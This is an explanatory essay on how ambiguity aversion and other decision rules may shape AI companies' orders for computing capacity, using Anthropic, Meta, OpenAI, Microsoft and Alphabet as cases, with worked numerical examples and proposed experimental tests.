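A company can thus behave as though it faced ambiguity when none of its directors does. An outside observer would have trouble telling this board from a single executive whose estimate ranges from 20% to 70%. The reverse can also happen at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Its orders may reflect his beliefs and attitudes even if everyone else involved is unsure.

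Executives also have their own wealth and careers to consider. Those who cashed in stock options early when ambiguity rose were protecting themselves, and they may not have made the same choice for their companies. An executive who will lose the job if a rival pulls ahead may fear falling behind more than shareholders do.

A shareholder who owns shares in several AI companies has less reason to worry about which one wins. If Microsoft turns customers away and they go to Amazon, a shareholder in both loses little. In the capacity example, removing the loss of position halved the maxmin order, so a diversified maxmin shareholder might want the company to order half as much as its equally cautious managers do. This gap would shrink if the lost customers went to a private company or gave up on AI.

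Lenders have yet another worst case, because they gain nothing from demand beyond what the borrower needs to repay them. Suppose a lender advances $100 million to a data-centre developer, with a chance of full repayment somewhere from 80% to 95%, and recovers $40 million if the developer defaults. A lender who averages the two probabilities breaks even at an interest rate of 8.6%, while a maxmin lender assumes 80% and needs 15%. A developer that is comfortable with ambiguity may therefore build less because its lender isn't. A company that pays from its own cash flow avoids this, so the same order could reflect different attitudes to ambiguity depending on who financed it.

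Economists often assume that the person with the idea is the one with a clear view of the odds. *Contracting for Innovation under Ambiguity* (Amarante, Ghossoub and Phelps, 2012) defines an innovation partly by outcomes not yet publicly known, and gives the entrepreneur a single probability distribution over them. The people asked to finance the idea have had less time to form one. If that is right, ambiguity aversion matters most when a company needs outside money.

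Financing patterns may not reveal whether investors follow Bewley's rule or Bayesian theory. In *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, Gans applies Bewley's rule to start-ups and finds that the main Bayesian predictions about experiments, venture funding and choice of strategy still hold. An investor who pays for a small trial before funding the whole project could be following either theory.

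### Investment waves

David Dicks and Paolo Fulghieri show in *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (2021) how ambiguity-averse investors can also make each other's projects more attractive. In their model, investors follow the maxmin rule, and entrepreneurs decide whether to pay to develop uncertain technologies. An investor who holds only one technology values it by the worst probability for that technology, but an investor who holds several values them by the worst case for the whole collection, which is rarely the worst case for every technology in it.

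An invented example shows the effect. Each technology pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the investor's best estimate of its chance of success is 40%. She is neutral towards risk. She thinks the estimate for any one technology could be wrong by 20 percentage points, but finds it implausible that all her estimates are that wrong at once. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the errors in percentage points. She considers every combination for which

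e₁² + e₂² + … ≤ 20²

If she holds n technologies in equal amounts, the worst case spreads the error evenly, so each estimate is too high by 20/√n points.

| Technologies held | Worst-case value of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 16 | 35 |

Suppose each technology costs 28 to develop. Nobody would pay to develop one or two, but four together would be worth developing. Each entrepreneur's decision therefore depends on how many others go ahead, and the industry can settle with either everyone or no one investing. A few new projects could start a boom even though the investor's estimate for each technology is still 40%. A risk-neutral Bayesian would pay 40 for each technology from the start, regardless of how many they held.

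Dicks and Fulghieri use this mechanism to explain why share prices, stock-market listings and takeovers in one sector can all surge without any change in the wider economy. In their account, investors become more optimistic during such a wave only because they are less afraid of being wrong about any one project. An observer could easily mistake this optimism for a response to new information about the technology.

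How well this fits AI depends on what investors are unsure about. If they are confident customers will pay for AI but don't know whose models or chips will win, holding all the contenders removes much of the ambiguity, and each new contender makes the others worth more. If they are unsure whether customers will pay at all, their estimates for all AI companies are likely to be wrong in the same direction. In the example, if all the estimates could be 20 points too high at once, each technology would be worth 20 no matter how many the investor held, and none would be worth developing.

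## What AI companies have said and done

Studies of drug makers and German manufacturers can only suggest how an AI company treats ambiguity. But AI executives have publicly explained some of their orders, and later results show how a few of those orders turned out. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given the fullest explanation.

### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's order

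In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing capacity if it thought powerful AI was so close. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners at intellectual work. He was at least 90% sure it would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three.

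He was less certain about when the revenue would arrive. He thought trillions of dollars might come one or two years after the technology, or possibly five, although he doubted the lag would be that long. Adding the two ranges puts the revenue date anywhere from 2028 to 2034. Yet he told Patel that he found it hard to see how trillions in revenue could fail to arrive before 2030. He evidently gave the late dates little weight, as a Bayesian does with the unlikely end of a distribution. A maxmin company would take a late date fully into account if any prior in its set made that date likely.

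Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, to about $10 billion a year. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Amodei had to decide early in 2026 how much capacity Anthropic should have at the end of 2027. He calculated that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would justify buying $1 trillion of computing a year by then, or $5 trillion over an assumed five-year commitment. The table shows what would happen to a company that bought that much.

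| Growth | Revenue per year at the end of 2027 | Left after paying $1 trillion for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1,000bn | 0 |
| Fivefold in both years | $250bn | −$750bn |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100bn | −$900bn |

He said that even revenue of $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt, and that no hedge could prevent it. Anthropic had therefore bought enough to do well in "pretty strong upside worlds" but not enough for another two years of tenfold growth. It accepted some risk of turning customers away and some risk of having bought too much.

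### Ruin without ambiguity

Amodei rejected the trillion-dollar order because of one bad outcome, without saying how likely it was. His reasoning could reflect either the maxmin rule or Bayesian decision-making, since a Bayesian company that could go bankrupt would also avoid the largest order, even if it thought fast growth was likely.

The capacity example shows this once it includes bankruptcy. As before, each extra unit gains 1 if demand is fast and loses 1 if it is slow. Now suppose the company fails if it loses more than 2, and failure destroys another 6 of future value. If demand is slow, the company fails at any order above 3.5. Raising the order from 3.5 to 5 adds 1.5(2p − 1) to expected profit, where p is the chance of fast demand, but it also adds an expected cost of 6(1 − p) from failure. The larger order is better only if

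1.5(2p − 1) > 6(1 − p), or p > 83%

| Rule | Order if the company cannot fail | Order if it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, p = 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian, p = 70% | 5 | 3.5 |
| Bayesian, p = 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Maxmin, 20% to 70% | 2 | 2 |
| Maxmin, 55% to 80% | 5 | 3.5 |
| Minimax regret, no probabilities | 3 | 3 |

A Bayesian company with any probability between 50% and 83% orders exactly 3.5, the most it can survive. An observer can learn from its order how much money it could lose, but very little about what it expects. Amodei's account matches this closely. Anthropic bought a lot, and he said that things would have to go "pretty badly" for it to be in financial trouble. The maxmin and regret companies also place orders between the extremes, so an observer can't tell from the size of the order which rule he used.

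His language leans slightly Bayesian. He gave probabilities for the technology, called late revenue unlikely and complained that some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet". But he put no number on the revenue lag, which mattered most for the order, and he called forecasting next year's demand a "hellish" problem. He could have said all of this whether he had a wide probability distribution in mind or none at all.

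Patel objected that a rival might buy the trillion dollars' worth of capacity. Amodei answered that the rival would gain something but might go bankrupt first. His answer addresses only the case of slow growth, in which a rival that ordered for fast growth goes bankrupt and Anthropic gains by having survived. If growth is fast, the rival survives too and takes the customers that Anthropic, having ordered less, cannot serve.

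An AI laboratory can also use spare computing capacity for research. Amodei described an imaginary company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, uses half of it to serve customers and half for research, and earns $150 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more of the capacity goes to research, and the company trains stronger models while losing money. That lowers the long-run cost of ordering too much capacity, but it doesn't reduce the risk of bankruptcy much, because research seldom brings in money the same year.

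### The shortfall of 2026

Within months, Anthropic had too little capacity. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *'It surprised us'* (May 2026) that Amodei said revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annual basis in the first quarter. Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth.

The company's accounts show a smaller jump, partly because quarterly totals smooth out growth within the quarter. The 2026 figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which reports on the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The figure for late 2025 depends on the year's total revenue of $4.6 billion, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, takes from the Wall Street Journal.

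| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth sustained for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.1bn | about 49% | about 5-fold |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | about 130% | about 28-fold |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | 144% | 36-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the capacity it had in early 2026 came largely from decisions it made when its revenue was around $1 billion a year or less. It had planned for tenfold growth, which was not overly cautious. Any company that orders less than the most it could conceivably sell will sometimes run short, whichever rule it follows, so this shortage alone does not show that the order was a mistake.

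The shortage at first made Anthropic's finances look better. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million. Amodei had told Patel to expect this, because in his view an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand.

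In the following quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than capacity it orders years ahead. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. The purchases complicate the newsvendor comparison, because when a company can rent capacity at short notice, a missing unit costs it the extra rent and not the whole sale. This weakens the argument for a large order in advance, but only while somebody has capacity to rent. Anthropic still says that customer demand exceeds the computing it has available.

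By autumn the worry had partly reversed. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites the analyst Henry Blodget's estimate that monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. A rate of 4% a month is about 60% a year. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, so customers can cut back quickly. Companies placing orders in March and in September could have made very different forecasts for the same product.

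Even so, the year may end close to Amodei's starting assumption. If revenue grew by another 47% in the fourth quarter, it would reach an annual rate of about $100 billion, ten times the rate at the start of the year.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. The 2 November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment. An earlier confidential draft mentioned at least $518 billion over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that estimates from different drafts count different things, so the increase does not show that Anthropic changed its mind.

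The contracts vary in how firmly they bind Anthropic. The table gives the largest ones as Tom's Hardware lists them from the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Lasts until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2bn | five-year leases, some starting in 2027 | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5bn | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
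| Amazon | at least $110bn | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or delivers late |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only if Nscale breaks the contract or misses its targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3bn | 2034 | For most of it, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

The SpaceXAI contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the right to leave it is valuable. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note on an investment firm's website, describes about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as either conditional or terminable by Anthropic. The rest, roughly three quarters, is firm. Anthropic also expects to spend $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

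Whether this order could ruin Anthropic depends on when the payments are due. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about half of the total by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. As a rough test, if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, against commitments of about $450 billion.

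Anthropic could cover that gap of $162 billion for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It expected to keep another $84.6 billion from its November share sale and a private placement, and it sold the shares for more than it had assumed. But if marketing and partner fees stayed at their recent 19% of revenue, they would use up nearly all the money left after covering the gap, and that doesn't include staff pay. Anthropic would probably survive one bad year. Several years without growth could sink the company, though leaving the SpaceXAI contract would help.

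This is a much safer order than the one Amodei rejected. After the first year, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, and Anthropic forecasts 2028 revenue of $190–200 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Computing would then take about 60% of revenue, compared with 48% in the second quarter of 2026. A Bayesian who believed the forecast could have placed this order. The forecast is far below the trillions that a "country of geniuses" is supposed to bring, so the order would make sense even for a company that expected AI to remain a very successful kind of software.

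Only part of the capacity depends on customers. At most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving them, and at least two thirds went on training, research and internal use. On thezvi's reading, the prospectus warns that Anthropic could fall behind its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic could therefore lose its position by falling behind in research as well as by turning customers away, so sales forecasts explain only part of the order.

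### Meta and the most optimistic case

Mark Zuckerberg faced similar uncertainty at Meta but recommended the opposite. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he told investors that some people expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a few years, while others thought it would take five years, seven years or longer. He thought Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases.

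Taken alone, that is the maximax rule, which considers only the best outcome. But Zuckerberg also described what Meta would do if superintelligence took longer. He said its advertising and recommendation systems could profitably use much more computing than they had. If Meta still had computing to spare, it would slow new construction while its needs caught up with what it had built.

A company's fallback use for spare capacity may explain its order better than any attitude to ambiguity. In the capacity example, a spare unit loses its full cost of 1. The table gives the orders when another part of the business can recover most of that cost.

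| Loss on each spare unit | Bayesian threshold | Bayesian order, p = 45% | Maxmin order, 20% to 70% | Minimax regret order, no probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |

If a spare unit loses only 0.2, the largest order is best at every probability above 17%. The Bayesian and maxmin companies both order 5, and Bewley's company would also make the change, because every prior in its range favours it. The order would show an observer only that Meta did not think fast demand very unlikely. A high probability of fast demand would also explain the order, but Zuckerberg didn't claim one. He attributed the timelines to "some people" and never said which he believed.

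He came closer to minimax regret reasoning in a September 2025 interview on the *Access* podcast. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was to build as though superintelligence were five years away and have it arrive in three. Meta would then be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history. The minimax regret rule compares mistakes in this way, but so does a Bayesian before multiplying the loss from each mistake by its probability. His remark fits either method, because "risk" in everyday use can mean the size of a loss or its likelihood.

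Zuckerberg and Amodei could reasonably have placed different orders for computers even if they thought fast growth in demand was equally likely. In the autumn of 2025, Meta's advertising business was growing by 26% a year, and the company had operating income of $20.5 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic had no second business that could use spare computers and no profits to pay for them.

Meta's fallback has probably become less reassuring since then. Its quarterly capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion in a year, and by October 2026 it planned to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. In autumn 2025, its operations were generating cash at a rate of about $120 billion a year, before capital spending. Meta would have to find a use in its advertising business for far more capacity than Zuckerberg was discussing when he made the argument. Slowing new construction also would not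 cancel leases already signed, including those that begin in 2028 and 2029.

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, described a more cautious part of the plan on the same call. Meta was preparing data-centre sites in stages so that it could add capacity quickly later, and looking for partnerships that gave it "option value". Cheap early stages make sense under nearly every decision rule, so readers can infer even less about Meta's beliefs from this part of the plan than from the large orders. The two executives' remarks are consistent if Meta is front-loading mostly sites and power, but its spending on servers suggests that the front-loading extends well beyond those.

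### OpenAI's two totals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has little business outside AI to fall back on. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He judged that having too little computing power was a more serious and more likely risk than having too much.

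Taken literally, this describes a Bayesian company that has not ordered enough capacity. A Bayesian company adds capacity until the chance of running short falls to o/(u + o), where o is the cost of an unused unit and u the cost of a missing one. If a missing unit costs twice as much as an unused one, the company stops when the chance of running short is one third. Whenever a shortage costs more than a surplus, the best order makes a shortage less likely than a surplus. A company that thinks a shortage is both more costly and more likely should therefore keep ordering, unless something prevents it.

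Money and supply are the obvious candidates. Altman may also have been defending further orders rather than describing the balance after them. Either way, he appealed to likelihood, which the probability-free version of minimax regret doesn't use.

In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The earlier total was about $1.4 trillion, but it covered eight years rather than five, so the annual figure fell by less than the total did, from $175 billion to about $120 billion. The two totals also may not cover the same contracts. OpenAI may have become less confident about demand, or lenders and shareholders may have become less willing to fund the spending, so the lower figure alone doesn't show that OpenAI itself had doubts.

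Altman also wrote that OpenAI was considering selling computing capacity to other companies. He said he did not want a government guarantee and that a company that made a bad bet should be allowed to fail. That is surprising from someone guarding against the worst case, though he was responding to a public dispute about whether OpenAI had sought such a guarantee.

### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company holding back. In February 2025 analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. The company replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but would still spend over $80 billion that fiscal year. In April Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including one in Ohio.

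Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the reasoning to Patel in two interviews that year. In February he said he was glad to be renting capacity for 2027 and 2028, because so much construction would bring prices down. In November he said he had not wanted Microsoft to fill its buildings with one generation of chips and spend four or five years paying for them, because each new generation needed different power and cooling.

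This argument for waiting depends on hardware improving. A Bayesian who was sure of strong AI demand could accept it if next year's chips were sufficiently better. It would also appeal to a company unsure which chips its customers would want. Anyone who took the cancelled leases as a loss of faith in AI had to explain why total spending kept growing.

A shortage followed the pause. In October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said she had expected to catch up with demand and had not. A year later demand still exceeded supply. The pause may not have caused the shortage, since a site at an early stage in spring 2025 might not have opened before 2027, and late deliveries by outside suppliers have also held Microsoft back. But a company that was mostly afraid of losing its competitive position would have been less willing to risk a shortage by pausing.

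### Alphabet and orders that customers guarantee

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He added that Alphabet could use the infrastructure across its businesses if it built too much. Zuckerberg gave the same argument and the same fallback a year later.

Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, then raised the figure to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. It also raised its plan for 2026 during the year. But Pichai did not sound certain of the outcome in November 2025, when he told the BBC that there was some irrationality in the AI boom and that no company, including his own, would be immune if the boom collapsed.

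Alphabet's repeated increases fit a Bayesian company whose forecast keeps improving. They fit less well with the maxmin company in the two-level capacity example, which keeps the same order while its beliefs change within a wide range. But Alphabet's revisions also reflect supply and customers' contracts, so they are only weak evidence against the maxmin rule.

Some of those contracts come from Anthropic. Its commitment to Google's cloud had risen to about $121.3 billion by 2 November 2026, roughly a quarter of the contracted work that Google's cloud unit reported in April. Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. When Google builds for that contract, Anthropic bears most of the uncertainty about AI demand, and Google mainly has to judge whether Anthropic will be able to pay. Microsoft and Amazon have similar contracts with Anthropic. An observer who treats all four companies'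 orders as independent judgements about AI is partly counting Anthropic's judgement several times.

The Tech Portal values Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic at more than $100 billion each. If Anthropic takes customers from Google's own AI models, Google recovers part of the loss through its shares, so it has less to lose than a company without a stake. If Anthropic fails, Google loses both an investment and a large customer at once. The stake therefore gives a cautious Google a reason to order less than it would if it were only a rival.

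### How far to trust the explanations

These executives were all speaking to people with an interest in their answers. Amodei was defending Anthropic against the charge that its orders were too small for its forecasts, and his remark about rivals' spreadsheets presented Anthropic's caution as competence. Zuckerberg was speaking to shareholders who might object to the cost, so he had good reason to mention a fallback. Altman wanted to reassure investors and a government that might have to deal with a failure. Microsoft was responding to an analyst's report. The wording of these statements is therefore a poor guide to which decision rule a company used, though that doesn't make the statements false.

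Misleading investors in the prospectus carries legal penalties, which makes its figures more reliable. Its warnings are less informative, because a company protects itself by listing every danger it can think of. Anthropic's list has 88 risk factors and runs to 93 pages, according to Mint. One warning, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, is that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate", but a company with a precise forecast would include that warning too.

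All these companies say demand exceeds supply, and all would like investors to believe it, so actions that cost money deserve more weight than statements. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing supports the claim better than any statement, at least for that quarter. Microsoft's paused projects are also more convincing than its general assurances.

Even a company's costly actions can be hard to connect with its beliefs about AI. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Two months later Anthropic disclosed the $900.9 billion in commitments. His statement and the commitments are compatible if the slowdown has to cover the whole industry, which is how thezvi reads Anthropic's position, and if customers would keep buying existing models during it. They are also compatible if Anthropic doesn't expect a slowdown to happen.

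In the table, "Bayesian" includes companies that use the multiplier rule, since their orders look the same.

| Case | Evidence | Rules that fit | Rules that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Ordered for strong growth but not for tenfold growth every year; feared bankruptcy; later ran short | Bayesian that could go bankrupt; maxmin; smooth ambiguity | Risk-neutral Bayesian with no cost of failure; maximax |
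| Meta, 2025–26 | Built for the most optimistic timelines; planned to use spare capacity in advertising | Bayesian, even with a fairly low probability; minimax regret; maxmin if the fallback is good | Maxmin if spare capacity would lose much of its value |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Called a shortage both worse and more likely than a surplus; later gave investors a lower total | Bayesian short of money or supply | Minimax regret without probabilities; Bayesian free to order any amount |
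| Microsoft, 2025–26 | Paused early projects to wait for better chips and lower prices; remained short of capacity | Bayesian with an option to wait; maxmin with an option to wait | Any rule dominated by loss of position; Bewley's rule, if the existing building plan was the status quo |
| Alphabet, 2024–26 | Called underinvesting the greater risk; raised its plans repeatedly; customers guaranteed part of the demand | Bayesian; minimax regret; maxmin if the fallback is good | Maxmin in the two-level example, where the order rarely moves |

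## Tests that would separate an ambiguity-averse company from a Bayesian one

A company's total spending usually fits several decision rules, so identifying the rule requires other measurements. The most direct is to ask the people who place the orders to choose between bets on AI revenue and bets with known odds.

### Bets on when the revenue arrives

Suppose a company's finance chief holds a bet that pays $1,000 if worldwide AI revenue first reaches $1 trillion a year between 2029 and 2031. A researcher offers to swap it for a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning $1,000, and raises that chance one point at a time from 1%. The chance at which she is first willing to swap is her matching probability for that period. Both options pay the same prize, so her dislike of risk doesn't affect her matching probability. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker prove in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large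 representative sample* that matching probabilities are enough to measure ambiguity attitudes.

One matching probability is hard to interpret, though. An answer of 33% could be her belief, or a belief of 40% that she has marked down because the odds are unknown. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that separates the two even if the researcher doesn't know what she believes. The researcher divides the future into three periods and asks about each period and each pair of periods. The answers below are invented.

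| The bet pays if AI revenue reaches $1 trillion | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 26% |
| In 2029–2031 | 33% |
| In 2032 or later, or never | 25% |
| By the end of 2031 | 54% |
| At any time except 2029–2031, or never | 46% |
| In 2029 or later, or never | 53% |

A Bayesian's answers for the three single periods must add up to 100%. Her answers for the three pairs must add up to 200%, because each period belongs to two pairs. Whatever she believes, her averages are therefore one third for single periods and two thirds for pairs. The finance chief's averages are 28% and 51%. Two indices measure how far she is from the Bayesian figures:

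Aversion = 1 − 0.28 − 0.51 = 0.21

Insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (0.51 − 0.28) = 0.31

Ambiguity aversion and insensitivity are both zero for a Bayesian. A respondent with positive aversion gives up some chance of winning to avoid unknown odds. If her insensitivity is 0.31, her answers rise only 69% as much as a Bayesian's when an event becomes more likely.

All six answers fit the line 0.05 + 0.69p, where p is the probability she would use if she were neutral towards ambiguity. Solving for p gives 30%, 41% and 29% for the three periods. If an observer took her first three answers as her beliefs, the probabilities would add up to only 84%.

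### What each decision rule predicts

*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) connects the indices to sets of priors. In a simple version, every prior in the set puts 69% of its weight on the finance chief's central belief, and the other 31% can be distributed in any way. The insensitivity index then equals 31%, and the ratio of the two indices shows how she weighs the best and worst cases. She puts about 84% of the weight on the worst case and 16% on the best. She treats any probability of revenue by the end of 2028 from 21% to 52% as possible.

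The table shows the indices under different rules. The multiplier rows assume a reference model in which the three periods are equally likely.

| Rule | Aversion | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with any attitude to risk | 0 | 0 |
| Maxmin, with the same set of priors | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Equal weight on best and worst cases, with the same set | 0 | 0.31 |
| Multiplier, if the prize equals θ | 0.22 | 0.07 |
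| Multiplier, if the prize is $1,000 and θ is $100 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Minimax regret, no probabilities | 0 | 1 |

Under the regret rule, if the lottery ticket wins with probability p, the most she can regret is p after choosing the bet and 1 − p after choosing the ticket. She therefore switches from the bet to the ticket when p passes 50%, however likely the event is.

The multiplier rows show that small prizes can hide ambiguity aversion. A company that guards against errors in its model when $100 billion is at stake has almost no reason to do so for $1,000, so the test would classify it as Bayesian. The smooth rule has a similar problem, because under it the aversion index is roughly the variance of an event's probability across the priors multiplied by the person's aversion to ambiguity, and that aversion can depend on the size of the prize. Researchers could repeat the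 questions with larger prizes, but not with prizes as large as a capacity order.

### How the bets could mislead

An executive's shares in her own company can also hide ambiguity aversion. If most of her wealth depends on early AI revenue, late revenue is her worst case with or without a $1,000 bet. A maxmin executive who considers the bet together with her shares would therefore judge every bet by the same pessimistic prior. Her answers would add up correctly, and she would look like a Bayesian who expects revenue to arrive late. The test detects her ambiguity aversion only if a bet could change which outcome is worst for her, or if she considers each bet separately. Baillon and colleagues argue in *Belief hedges* that people usually treat choices in isolation, though a finance chief may be better than most at seeing how her bets fit together.

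The researcher also has to pay all prizes, including those from lottery tickets, on the same date. January 2032 would work in this example, because everyone would know by then which period was right. The milestone should cover the whole industry, so that no single executive can influence it much. It should also concern revenue rather than what AI systems can do, because people can be averse to one kind of uncertainty and not another. For example, in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, both indices are zero if the researcher divides the balls into red, odd-numbered non-red and even-numbered non-red. They usually aren't zero if the researcher divides them into red, black and yellow.

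None of the three periods should be very unlikely. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, found that people gave very unlikely events too much weight, especially when they considered each event alone. Baillon and colleagues recommend events with a probability between 5% and 95%, so an early period that ends next month would be a poor choice.

Time pressure can also distort the results. In the working version of the 2018 paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) asked 104 students in Rotterdam to bet €20 on how the Amsterdam stock index would move during the session, which lasted about 25 minutes. Average insensitivity was around 0.15 without time pressure but 0.34 when students had 25 seconds for each question. Time pressure did not change their aversion to ambiguity, which was close to zero throughout. Individual students' scores in two rounds had correlations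 of 0.70 to 0.89, so the method seems to measure something stable about a person, at least over half an hour.

Some evidence links these small bets to larger decisions. In their Dutch sample, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker found that more insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business. Aversion was only weakly related to owning shares. But even a perfect measurement of a finance chief would describe one person, and a board that votes or defers to a founder could act quite differently. A researcher could ask the whole committee to answer together and compare that with its members' separate answers.

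The two indices also can't fully separate what a person knows from how cautious she is unless the researcher assumes a particular kind of set of priors. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) has the same limitation. It describes a method in which a person can bet on an event, bet against it or choose a mixture whose value doesn't depend on ambiguity. The range of terms on which she prefers the mixture reflects both her aversion to ambiguity and how much of it she perceives.

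### More than three periods

Companies often plan with more than three cases. A belief hedge is a set of events that makes the method work for any number of them. It has to meet two conditions:

- Each period appears in exactly half of the events, so the average probability of the events is 50% whatever the person believes.
- The total size of the events containing a period is the same for every period, where size means the share of all periods that an event covers.

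The second condition ensures that moving probability from one period to another does not look like a change in insensitivity. The general indices are

Aversion = 1 − 2 × average matching probability

Insensitivity = 1 − Cov(matching probability, size)/Var(size)

The covariance divided by the variance is the slope of a line through her answers, with size on the horizontal axis. With three periods, these formulas give the same 0.21 and 0.31 as before.

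With six periods, asking about every possible combination would take 62 questions. A researcher could instead ask only about each single period and each set of five. Those events also form a belief hedge, and they take 12 questions, which an executive might finish.

### Orders before and after news

Outsiders can rarely offer executives bets, but they can sometimes see how orders respond to news. In the capacity example, demand is either 1 or 5 units of $100 billion each. A risk-neutral company gains from a larger order only if the chance of fast demand is above 50%. Suppose good news gradually raises the whole range of probabilities a company considers reasonable. The Bayesian companies in the table use the midpoint of that range, and the smooth company gives equal weight to its two ends.

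| Range | Risk-neutral Bayesian | Risk-averse Bayesian, coefficient 1 | Smooth, α = 1 | Risk-neutral maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–60% | 1 | 1.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 40–70% | 5 | 2.10 | 3.16 | 2 |
| 49–79% | 5 | 2.29 | 5 | 2 |
| 51–81% | 5 | 2.33 | 5 | 5 |
| 65–95% | 5 | 2.69 | 5 | 5 |

A company with multiplier preferences, θ = 1 and the midpoint as its reference model orders the same quantities as the risk-averse Bayesian. A company that minimises regret without using probabilities orders 3 in every case.

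A sudden jump in the order is weak evidence for maxmin because the risk-neutral Bayesian's order jumps too. Unlike that Bayesian, the maxmin company keeps an intermediate order while its beliefs improve a great deal. If it is also risk-averse, its order then rises gradually instead of jumping.

To run this test, an observer needs to know when the company signed its contracts, since capital spending reflects much older decisions. The observer also needs to know how far each piece of news moved the company's beliefs. Public forecasts are a poor measure of an AI laboratory's beliefs, because the laboratory may have known about its own model's abilities for months before the release surprised everyone else. If it had already changed its orders, it would seem to ignore the news.

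The cost of changing plans can also make a Bayesian company look like a maxmin one. Suppose the risk-averse Bayesian starts with a probability of 45% and an order of 1.90, and any change to the order would cost $10 billion in fees and redesign. At 55%, an order of 2.10 would be better, but only by about $2 billion, so the company keeps its order at 1.90. It waits until the probability reaches about 67%, then raises the order to 2.35 in one step. Contracts that require payment even for unused capacity can similarly discourage cuts, and a shortage of chips can prevent increases.

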